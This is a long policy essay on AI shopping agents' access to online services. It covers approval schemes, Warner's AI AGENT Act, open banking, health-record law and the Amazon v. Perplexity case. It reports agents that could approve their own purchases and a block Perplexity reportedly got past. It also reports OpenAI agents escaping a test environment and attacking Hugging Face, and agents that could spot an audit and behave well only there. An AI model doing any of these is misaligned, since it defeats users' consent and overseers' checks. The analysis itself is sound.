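Critics say that a user who has to approve everything might as well do the task alone. This objection applies mainly to agents that stop at every click, since one that compares forty kettles and asks a single question at the end still saves the user work. The objection is stronger when the user can't answer in time. An agent that waits overnight for a cheap train ticket may find one and lose it before the user wakes up. An open mandate solves this if the seller accepts it. A service can also combine questions, for example by showing five bills on one screen with a name and amount for each.

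The agent could also answer the confirmation request itself. A code sent by email protects very little if the agent can read the user's mailbox, and an agent that controls a whole computer can click "Approve" in any window on it. AP2 requires that no AI model run the approval screen, but it lets one company provide both the agent and the screen. In one version of the scheme, the agent's maker signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's, so the bank has only the maker's assurance that a person approved.

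1Password asks for approval in its own desktop app, outside the browser the agent controls. The company accepts that this can't protect against an attacker who can run programs under the user's account on the same Mac, as a hijacked coding agent might. The best answer to this objection is approval by fingerprint on a phone the agent can't reach, though this assumes the user has such a phone and can use it.

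The remaining danger is that a service will use confirmation to make agents impractical. Without banning shopping agents, a retailer that dislikes them could ask the user to approve every item in the cart and let each request expire after thirty seconds, while asking for no such approvals from people who shop by hand. AP2 lets a merchant bring the user back if the merchant is unsure it can meet the request, and a retailer could claim to be unsure about every order.

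Users and regulators can use the formula to test such a practice. A retailer that asks users to confirm the purchase of a $60 kettle would have to believe that agents get far more orders wrong than people do, or that returns are much more expensive than they seem, and it should have records to support either belief. A retailer that doesn't require a fingerprint from people who order kettles themselves should need evidence before it requires one from customers who send an agent, as it would under qualified neutrality.

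## The view that the law should require access on set terms

A retailer has little reason to collect or share such evidence unless somebody can demand it. At the moment only the large companies on either side can make demands, and they settle access in private deals, such as Meta's with Walmart, in which the user takes no part. If Amazon and Meta fail to agree, Meta's agent can't buy the user a kettle at Amazon. Even if they agree, the terms may suit both companies but be bad for the user. For instance, Meta might promise that its agent will always show Amazon's sponsored products first.

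Supporters of legislation think Congress should set the terms for agents' access. A large service would have to admit any agent that met published requirements, and the agent's maker would have to keep it secure and loyal to its user. When Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a bill along these lines, Warner wrote that "AI agents must be accountable to the people they serve". The law would need both duties, because it would be reckless to make a shop admit agents that nobody had to keep secure.

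*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces this approach to the American telephone network. In 1968, in a case about a device called the Carterfone, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had to let customers attach other makers' equipment. But AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began requiring customers to rent a protective device that sat between their equipment and its lines. The requirement ended only in the late 1970s, when equipment makers could register their products with the regulator instead.

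### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists four main parts of the introduced bill: a right to delegate, a duty on platforms to admit agents, duties on the agents, and a federal register. All four appear in the June draft. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and a senator would have to introduce it again.

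The draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), published by Senator Mark Warner's office, applies to "large online platforms". These are consumer services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. They can be shops, social networks, personal finance services or AI services. Amazon qualifies, but an independent kettle shop or a regional bank doesn't, so a customer of that bank couldn't rely on the Act to have an agent pay a $400 electricity bill.

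The draft calls a qualifying agent a "custodial user agent". The user must have expressly authorised it to act "in a transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". An agent that uses the user's password and poses as the user would presumably not qualify.

Each covered platform would have to maintain an interface through which such agents could shop, post and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". An agent would get no more access than its user has, much as Bandara and colleagues propose. If Amazon gives its own shopping assistant an interface, it would have to offer competing agents one that works equally well. It also couldn't change the interface or its terms in ways that unreasonably undermine their access. That restriction might well cover a retailer that asks for approval of every item and lets each request expire after thirty seconds.

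Davis Wright Tremaine describes this interface as a separate "door" for agents and notes that the bill doesn't deal with agents that control the user's own browser. An extension such as Claude in Chrome would therefore seem to gain nothing from the Act unless Anthropic connected it to the new interfaces.

The reasons that services now give for refusing agents would fare very differently under the draft.

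| Reason for refusing an agent | Would the draft allow it? |
|---|---|
| Its maker hasn't registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes |
| The user has withdrawn permission | Yes |
| It repeatedly helps with fraud | Yes |
| It stores passwords carelessly | Yes, if it breaks a security standard that the platform has filed with the FTC |
| It checks a price thousands of times an hour | The platform may limit it or charge a fee in proportion to the cost and risk |
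| It ignores the shop's recommendations | No |
| Its maker hasn't signed a commercial deal with the platform | No |

Amazon could no longer exclude a registered agent "at our sole discretion", as its terms now allow. But it could still object to the way Muse stores login details, and the draft gives platforms considerable discretion over security. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must send the FTC a report, tell the agent's maker why, and give the maker 14 days (a provisional figure, bracketed in the draft) to fix the problem. The platform may keep the agent out in the meantime.

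The maker can appeal, but the FTC may overrule the platform only if the refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by" what the platform submitted. That test is easier for the platform to meet than the one Pattison and colleagues propose, which would require it to show that no milder measure would work. The draft also sets no deadline for the FTC's decision. It doesn't require the platform to tell the user anything, so a user whose agent is shut out may still first learn of it when charged a late fee.

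### What agents would owe their users

An agent would have to protect its user's data, follow the user's instructions and act with the care of an "ordinarily prudent person". It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense or use the data for advertising or profiling. It would have to keep a record of its actions and show it to the user on request. The user couldn't waive any of these duties, so the agent's maker couldn't remove them through its terms of service.

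The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push agent makers towards subscriptions and flat fees. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, in which Senator Mark Warner's office explains the draft, also accepts advertising based on what the user is currently looking at, and possibly commissions from sellers, provided that the agent doesn't put the user's interests second.

Agent makers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interfaces. They might be able to register by declaring that they comply, after which the FTC or an independent certification body would have 180 days to evaluate them. The draft is unclear on whether an agent could start work before the evaluation. The FTC could cancel the registration of a maker that broke the rules. In setting fines, it would count each affected user as a separate violation, so an unlawful block on an agent with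 a million users could count as a million violations.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would have 180 days to identify open technical standards or write its own. The standards would cover credentials limited to certain tasks, proof of an agent's identity, immediate withdrawal of permission and records that an auditor can check. Web Bot Auth could supply part of this, and the delegation tokens proposed by South, Marro and colleagues could supply more. The timetable looks muddled, though, because platforms would have to document their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST's deadline for the standards those interfaces should follow.

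### Can anyone check that an agent is loyal?

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, supports the aims of the draft and likes that it covers the platforms' own assistants. If an Amazon customer chose Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure that Alexa served the customer's interests. But she thinks the technology needed to enforce this doesn't exist yet. Regulators would need a reliable record of what an agent did and why, and they can't trust the agent's own explanation of its reasoning. When several agents work together, it may also be impossible to trace a bad result to the one that caused it.

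The draft requires less than this, because its record need only cover an agent's actions. Such a log is feasible, and 1Password already keeps one of the logins it releases. The log would show that an agent bought a $60 kettle when a similar one cost $45, but not whether the agent judged the first kettle to be better, made a mistake, or favoured a seller that pays the agent's maker a commission.

Goodman adds that the user's interests can be unclear. Shoppers care about price and quality, but also about status, ethics and looks. An agent often has to guess how much each matters, and an honest wrong guess can look just like self-dealing.

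This objection is strong if the FTC has to judge single purchases, but weaker if it looks for patterns across many. An auditor could set up two test sellers that offer the same kettle at the same price, choose at random which of them pays a commission, and send the agent shopping 1,000 times. A neutral agent would choose the paying seller about 500 times, and very rarely more than 550. If the agent chose that seller 600 times, the auditor would have good evidence of disloyalty without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning. However, if the agent could recognise the test shop, its maker could have it behave well only there, as some carmakers did with emissions tests.

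Goodman doesn't think the missing technology is fatal either, because a law can push companies to develop it if the regulator is capable enough. She is less confident about the regulator. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to politics. She says the registration requirement in particular may assume the agency is more independent than it is. An administration that disliked an AI company could use the register to keep its agents off every large platform at once.

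The draft's wording also seems to let platforms refuse every agent if the FTC does nothing. The law would take effect one year after enactment even if the FTC had written no rules. But platforms may refuse any agent whose maker hasn't registered, and nobody can register until a register exists. Congress could prevent this by treating a maker's own declaration as valid until the FTC provided something better.

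### Who could register

*A Framework for America's AI Future*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, presents the bill as a way for startups to compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. Registration might make that harder. Meta can easily pay lawyers to complete the forms and auditors to certify its agent. The non-waivable duties and per-user fines could frighten a company with five employees, and a 180-day wait could use up much of its money.

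The draft also counts a person who runs an agent only for themselves as a provider. Someone who installs an open-source agent on a laptop would have to register with a federal agency before the agent could buy anything through Amazon's interface. They would also owe duties of loyalty to themselves, which makes little sense.

Warner's office defends registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the personality quiz through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. This is a good reason to register companies that hold many people's data. It hardly applies to somebody who runs an agent for one account. Exempting such people would add little risk, because the platform could still limit their requests and ask them to confirm purchases.

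A lighter register would also be easier to abuse. If the FTC let makers register by declaring that they meet the requirements, as the draft would allow, the people behind a fraudulent quiz could do the same. Until the evaluation is complete, self-declaration also falls short of the checkable requirements that Zhang and Xu favour.

### What platforms would bear

A covered platform would have to build and document the interface, file its security standards and report each refusal made under them. This would be a modest expense for Amazon, and the 50-million threshold exempts smaller businesses. Platforms could also charge fees, which must be "reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity, and risk", so they could recover what heavy users cost them but couldn't set a price meant to drive those users away. Agent makers could ask the FTC to review a fee.

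Platforms have better grounds to complain about losses. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the bill doesn't say who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction or follows a prompt injection. Their example is a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The hotel has kept a room free, the user never wanted it at that price, and the platform had no right to refuse the agent. The bill also doesn't settle when an agent's action legally binds its user.

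The draft hands part of this problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm to businesses from agents' fraud, misuse and "genuine mistake". Platforms would have to admit agents before knowing what protection they might get. It would be fairer to decide this in the statute. The law could, for example, make the agent's maker pay when the agent exceeds its recorded instructions, since the maker is best able to prevent that.

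The security objection became more vivid on the day Warner introduced the bill, when OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 agents carried out the attack. These were models under test, not shopping assistants, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would misbehave. But it does support the clauses that let a platform cut off a dangerous agent. It also makes the word "repeatedly" in the fraud clause seem unwise, because a platform shouldn't have to wait for a second attack. Under the draft, a platform would have to rely on its security standards to act after the first.

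### Open banking

Banks already face laws of this kind. Open banking rules require them to give companies chosen by a customer access to that customer's accounts.

Since January 2018, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive has let a licensed company read a customer's payment accounts, or start payments from them, with the customer's consent. The bank can't insist on a contract with that company. It may refuse access only for objective and documented reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised use, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. The company needs the licence whether or not it uses AI, so an agent's maker could in principle obtain one and have the agent pay the electricity bill this way. The bank would still ask the customer to approve the payment under the rules on strong authentication.

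To enter the market, a company that initiates payments needs €50,000 in initial capital as well as insurance. The legal right of access also didn't guarantee a usable service. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority had to publish an opinion on obstacles created by banks, such as asking customers to confirm consent they had already given to the other company. Britain avoided some of these problems by being more specific. In 2017 its competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build interfaces to a common standard and to pay for a body to oversee the work. More than ten million people and businesses now use the system.

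The American version has gone much worse. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) didn't complete the rule that implements it until October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, the rule covers banks with at least $850 million in assets. These banks must give customers and authorised third parties 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and some personal details. The largest banks were due to comply in April 2026.

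Banks sued as soon as the rule came out. In August 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the rule, and on 29 October a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates (CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*). The bureau first planned a quick interim rule but switched in January 2026 to a full process with public comments (CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite*, 2026). By 6 August it had sent a new proposal for White House review, which Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) describes as one of the last steps before publication. At that point, sixteen years after Congress created the right, banks still had no deadline in force for honouring it.

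The main dispute is now over whether banks may charge for access. The 2024 rule forbids them to charge third parties, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban. In *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, Berry (2026) found that experts expected either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on the details. Fees could add up quickly for agents. An agent that checks a balance every hour makes 720 requests in 30 days, so a fee of one cent per request would come to $7.20 a month.

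Whether an AI agent could use this right depends on who counts as the customer's representative. The statute defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual", though Congress was surely thinking of people and companies when it passed the law in 2010. Under the 2024 rule, a third party must obtain the customer's signed authorisation and promise to limit its use of the data. Software can't make that promise, so the agent's maker would presumably be the authorised third party, acting through the agent.

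The rewrite could close this route. In August 2025, the CFPB sought public comment on four questions, including who can serve as a representative. It asked what would happen if only someone with fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) could qualify. Many budgeting apps probably wouldn't qualify then. An agent registered under Warner's bill might have a better claim, because the bill would impose duties of that kind.

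Even a generous rule would help an agent with only part of the job of paying the electricity bill, because Section 1033 concerns information. The agent could read the balance and get the details needed to collect a payment through another payment network, but the bank wouldn't have to let it press "Pay" on the bank's own site. Major banks are moving to keep agents out of customer accounts, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation.

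### Medical records

The United States has done better with health records. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information. Makers of certified record software must offer a standard API that lets an app chosen by the patient fetch their record. These companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

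The rules contain exceptions for privacy, security and the prevention of harm, each with conditions. A security measure, for instance, has to address a specific risk and apply to everyone consistently. This is close to what Pattison and colleagues want from websites, and courts have already applied the rules to a dispute over bots. PointClickCare, which supplies record software to nursing homes, showed practically unreadable CAPTCHAs to accounts it suspected of being automated. The CAPTCHAs blocked Real Time Medical Systems, a company that the nursing homes had hired to analyse their patients' records. PointClickCare said it was protecting the security and performance of its system. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order to stop using those CAPTCHAs against Real Time, because they probably amounted to information blocking.

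The bots in that case worked for nursing homes, not patients, and the court was ruling on a temporary order. Still, the decision shows that judges can examine a claim about security and reject it, which critics of mandatory access sometimes doubt. In December 2025 the health department proposed going further by stating in the rules that "access" covers access by automated means, including autonomous AI systems. That would make it hard for a hospital or software company to argue that a request doesn't count because an AI agent made it.

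Health law does less to make apps act loyally toward their users. Once a patient sends a record to an app, the main federal medical privacy law usually stops protecting it, because that law binds hospitals and insurers but few independent apps. Patients got the right to send their records anywhere before anyone imposed strong duties on the recipients. Warner's bill would avoid that gap by making such duties a condition of access.

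### Broader rules in Europe and Britain

The EU's Digital Markets Act comes closest to a general access law for large platforms. It requires the largest platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers", to give users and anyone they authorise free and continuous access to the data those users have provided or generated. An agent could use this to fetch its user's order history from a gatekeeper's shop, but not to place a new order. Goodman sees the Act as a model for Warner's interface, but warns that the EU has struggled to enforce its interoperability rules against Meta and Apple.

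Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require businesses in a chosen sector to share a customer's data with an authorised person and to let that person act for the customer. Ministers could start with energy suppliers, set rules suited to paying bills and switching supplier, and wait until those rules had worked before covering shops. Warner's bill would instead cover shops, social networks and the largest banks at once, and let the FTC decide which of them need special terms.

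## Whether the user's permission is enough in law

Congress hasn't passed Warner's bill, so American courts have to settle disputes over shopping agents with older laws. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 anti-hacking law. Customers had let Perplexity's assistant into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out. In March 2026 a trial judge found that the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's. An appeals court threw out her order in August, holding that Perplexity had probably never entered Amazon's computers because its users were the ones who did. The court didn't decide whose permission counts.

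### Amazon's warnings and the lawsuit

The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's computer and follows instructions from Perplexity's servers. To find a $60 kettle on Amazon, for example, it sends the servers encrypted screenshots of the store's pages, or copies of the pages' code, and the servers send back the next step, such as which button to click. Perplexity deletes the screenshots within 30 days, according to PPC Land's summary of the company's appeal brief.

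The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that in November 2024 Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says it first detected Comet in its store in August 2025. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September, sent a formal demand on 31 October and sued on 4 November.

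Much of the dispute was about Comet's user-agent string. Amazon wanted Perplexity to change it to show when the assistant was active, and Perplexity refused. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said the change would allow it to block the assistant.

### What counts as unauthorised access

According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, a company bringing a civil claim of this kind must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do, and so obtained information from a "protected computer". The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. Nearly every computer on the internet counts as protected, because the definition includes any computer used in interstate commerce. The same wording defines a crime, so an interpretation that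 helps Amazon win a lawsuit could also help a prosecutor convict somebody.

Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Power ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts into one place. With its users' permission, it used their Facebook accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power switched to other addresses. The court held Power liable for carrying on after the letter.

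The judges in that case compared Facebook to a bank with safe deposit boxes. A man may have the key to a friend's box and the friend's permission to open it, but if he turns up with a shotgun and the bank bans him, he needs the bank's permission too. By the same reasoning, Perplexity would need permission from both Amazon and its customer.

Later decisions interpreted the Act more narrowly, which helped Perplexity. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because his job gave him access to the database and his bad motive didn't change that. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, and said that to "access" a computer means to enter it or a part of it, such as a folder.

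In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. The court reasoned that copying public pages isn't access "without authorization", because nothing restricts access to them. An agent that compares kettle prices while signed out should therefore be fairly safe under this Act. The decision is much less help to an agent that places an order, because the customer's account is behind a password.

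### An injunction that never took effect

Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues) on 9 March 2026. She found that Perplexity's Comet had probably entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon*. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to delete the customer data its agent had collected there. The law firm WSGR notes that Chesney still considered it a close question.

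The judge refused to suspend the injunction for the whole appeal but delayed it for seven days, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused it on 17 March, just before it was due to take effect, and on 30 March granted a stay for the rest of the appeal. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, confirms that the injunction never came into force.

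Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June. According to a wire report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 Act was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

Judge Milan Smith, who wrote the ruling of 4 August, began with the Supreme Court's definition of access as entering a computer. He found that, on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's own machines had not entered Amazon's. The judges thought the Electronic Frontier Foundation's brief gave the clearest explanation of how Comet works. Amazon's own expert had also conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity", PPC Land reports.

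Amazon's better argument was that Perplexity enters the store through the assistant. The court answered that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that this word refers to a person or a company. The assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it can't be the one who enters. The judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, but they held that neither in itself amounts to entering.

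The conclusion that the user is the one who enters seems to be the weakest part of the reasoning. Even if the assistant is a tool, Perplexity rather than the user may be operating it. When a user asks for a kettle under $60, for example, Perplexity's servers select what to click. Judge Tung described this possibility in the remark about the key, and it closely resembles the safe deposit box in *Power Ventures*.

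The court gave two reasons for not following *Power Ventures*. The judges in that case had mostly discussed authorisation and had assumed, with little analysis, that Power accessed Facebook. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*.

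The court also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension that only collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. It accepted that Comet's assistant does more than this. In the law firm Ropes & Gray's reading, the important point was that Perplexity's servers, like BrandTotal's, did not contact the site directly.

The court supported its interpretation with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule also applies in civil cases when the same words define a crime. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have committed a crime by helping it. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an assistant. This is a good reason for caution, and it makes the weakness in the rest of the argument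 less important, because any real doubt about whether the user or Perplexity operates the assistant counts in Perplexity's favour.

California has a similar law with a wider definition of access, which includes "causing input to" a computer. A server that sends the assistant a command to click "Add to cart" arguably causes input to Amazon's computers. But the court held that under California's law, too, the user was the person accessing Amazon or causing the access, so it rejected both claims for the same reason.

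To get an injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would suffer harm that money couldn't repair. It argued that the assistant might not find customers the best price or product. The judges considered this harm rather abstract. They also expected users who had chosen the assistant to blame the assistant for a worse shopping experience, which partly answers the worry that customers will blame the retailer for an agent's mistakes. The judges found little evidence for Amazon's cybersecurity concerns, and thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice.

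The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order and the evidence the court had at that stage, and it binds only courts in the Ninth Circuit. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved a $5,000 loss. They also left open whether a maker with more control over its agent might count as the one accessing a site, and whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law, which covers wrongs such as interference with another company's property. In a footnote, they confirmed that Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

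### The rehearing request and the new complaint

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and applied an earlier decision of their own court, according to MLex (2026). Amazon also warned that website owners would lose control over "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused the request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

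Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin reported on 21 September that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that Perplexity's own servers showed to be false. The appeals court had relied heavily on the statement that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. If Amazon proved that they did, the trial court could reach a different result without contradicting the August ruling, because the facts would be different.

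According to Constantin, the amended complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. This makes sense after August, because a contract claim doesn't depend on who "accessed" a computer. But Amazon's contract is with its customers. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would presumably have to show that Perplexity itself had accepted its terms, perhaps when it used its own accounts for "Buy with Pro", or that Perplexity had wrongfully led customers to break their contracts.

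### When the browser runs in the maker's cloud

If the user sends ChatGPT's cloud browser to buy the kettle, the requests reach Amazon from OpenAI's computer instead of the user's, so OpenAI lacks the fact that helped Perplexity most. Cooley warns that agents face greater legal risk when they don't relay requests through the customer's computer, and WSGR advises agent makers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' websites. Meta's assistant, Muse, also runs in its maker's cloud, so Meta can't rely on the ruling as confidently as Perplexity can.

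Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, compares Amazon's case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute over tickets for Hannah Montana concerts. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets before other people could. As Goldman understands the facts, which remain unclear, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many of its own network addresses to make the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds.

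If responsibility always falls on the person who uses a tool, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. Goldman thinks the cases could be reconciled if Amazon deserves to win against Perplexity on other legal grounds, or if a software maker becomes responsible once it does enough to help its users. He objects that nobody has said how much help is enough, so companies could spend a lot on lawyers and still get inconsistent answers.

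The law could distinguish between agents by whether the provider's equipment stands between the user and the website. RMG's equipment stood between the brokers and Ticketmaster, relaying traffic through RMG's addresses, much as OpenAI's computer stands between the user and Amazon. On the evidence the appeals court had, Perplexity's servers didn't stand between the user and Amazon. A rule based on this difference would be easy to apply, but it would leave cloud agents much more exposed legally than local ones.

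Makers of cloud agents could rely on another case that Goldman mentions. The cable company Cablevision let customers record television programmes on its own machines, in its own building. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy. Makers of cloud agents could argue that users similarly control the cloud computers their agents run on.

The comparison is imperfect because *Cablevision* was about copyright, and the recorder carried out the customer's exact command, whereas a shopping agent decides which kettles to look at and what to click. The argument is stronger when the user has chosen the kettle and approved the order than when the user only asked for "something nice for the kitchen". Users might also still face criminal liability, wherever the browser runs.

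If the law depended on whose computer sends the request, OpenAI would face a greater risk of a hacking claim than Perplexity, even though ChatGPT's cloud browser signs its requests and Perplexity's Comet assistant doesn't identify itself. Courts that want agents to be open about what they are should give some weight to whether an agent identified itself and left the site when told to.

### What the user risks

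The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the user as the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Goldman asks where that leaves users, since they would then also be the ones breaking Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves.

Breaking a website's rules usually isn't hacking. The judges in *Power Ventures* held that violating a site's terms of use doesn't by itself make anyone liable under the Act. A customer who signs in to their own account with their own password is in a fairly strong position. That position would be weaker if Amazon had closed the account or specifically told that customer to stay away, and the customer came back under another name.

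Even then, a civil claim would require a $5,000 loss. If an investigator costs Amazon $100 an hour, the investigator would have to spend 50 hours on that one shopper to reach that amount. A prosecutor can bring the basic criminal charge without proving that loss, which helps explain why the appeals court worried about users, although a prosecution over a kettle still seems very unlikely.

Contract claims are the more realistic danger, as *hiQ* illustrates. After hiQ won on the hacking question, a trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake ones. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent order to stop.

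But hiQ was a business that scraped profiles for profit. Someone who buys one kettle through Comet causes Amazon very little loss, since Amazon still sells the kettle and at most misses the chance to show some advertisements. Suing that person would cost far more than Amazon could recover, while closing the account is cheaper and doesn't require going to court. A user who depends on an account therefore has more reason to fear the retailer's own penalties than a lawsuit.

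Goldman is uneasy about relying on such contracts, because if every website could create serious legal liability through its terms, people would have to research whether they had permission before each visit. But Amazon has made its wishes about Comet very clear, and he asks why the law shouldn't support them. He adds that website owners need some legal power to fend off attacks but will tend to claim more than they need.

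A reasonable compromise would let Amazon enforce its rule by blocking the agent, but not by seeking damages from a customer who has caused no measurable loss. Courts could largely achieve this with ordinary contract law, which mainly compensates for actual losses.

### Blocking without going to court

A retailer doesn't need a statute to refuse a request, so Rijo's statement that retailers now face "agent traffic no statute lets them bar" could give the wrong impression. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, and didn't order it to let anyone in. Amazon can still look for signs of Comet's assistant and show it an error page, and it blocked Muse less than seven weeks after the ruling.

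Agent makers may try to get around such blocks, as Amazon says Perplexity did in August 2025. The ruling could leave neither the company nor the user liable under the Act when this happens. Perplexity might avoid liability, even if it defeated the block on purpose, because it isn't the one who enters the site. The user may not know that a software update has defeated the block, and so wouldn't have knowingly bypassed it.

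Other laws might fill this gap. WSGR mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or supplying tools made for that purpose. Amazon would have to show that its barrier protects such works, perhaps the text and pictures on its product pages. WSGR also mentions trespass to chattels, or interfering with somebody else's movable property, such as a server. In California the owner generally has to show that the interference damaged the computer or impaired how it works. Amazon would struggle to show this for one kettle order, but might have a case if thousands of agents slowed its store down.

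These laws would affect how an agent's maker may respond to a block, but not whether Amazon may impose one. The August ruling makes it harder for Amazon to use hacking law against an agent that works the way the court understood Comet to work, but it doesn't give Perplexity or its users a right to have Amazon serve that agent.

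## Whether services can tell users' agents from other bots

Amazon can block only the agents it recognises, and Meta's agent Muse did not identify itself by name. Rules in robots.txt apply to named visitors, so Amazon had to rely on its Conditions of Use instead (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*).

To let customers' agents buy things while keeping out scrapers and thieves, a retailer has to know whether a visitor is automated, who operates it and whether a customer sent it. When an agent doesn't identify itself, the retailer has to judge by the visitor's computer and behaviour, and will sometimes mistake a person for an agent.

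### How sites treat a declared agent

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how much a visitor's name changes what a site sends back. Cloaking means showing different pages to different kinds of visitors. The researchers' program requested the same page under more than a dozen names within a minute or two, changing only the name in the user-agent string.

Each round began and ended with a request under Chrome's name, with the other names in random order in between. Pages change by themselves as adverts rotate and headlines move, so the program made a third Chrome request at a random point. Any difference in how a site treated that request had to be chance, so the researchers used these differences to measure false alarms. They counted a refusal of another name only when all three Chrome requests succeeded.

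The study started from the 10,000 most popular domains in a ranking dated 18 October 2026. After the researchers removed duplicates and domains that gave Chrome no usable page, 4,705 sites remained. They tested up to three pages on each site from a university network. The table shows, for each name, the share of sites that at least once refused a request using that name or responded with a different page.

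| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that sent a different page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the third request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

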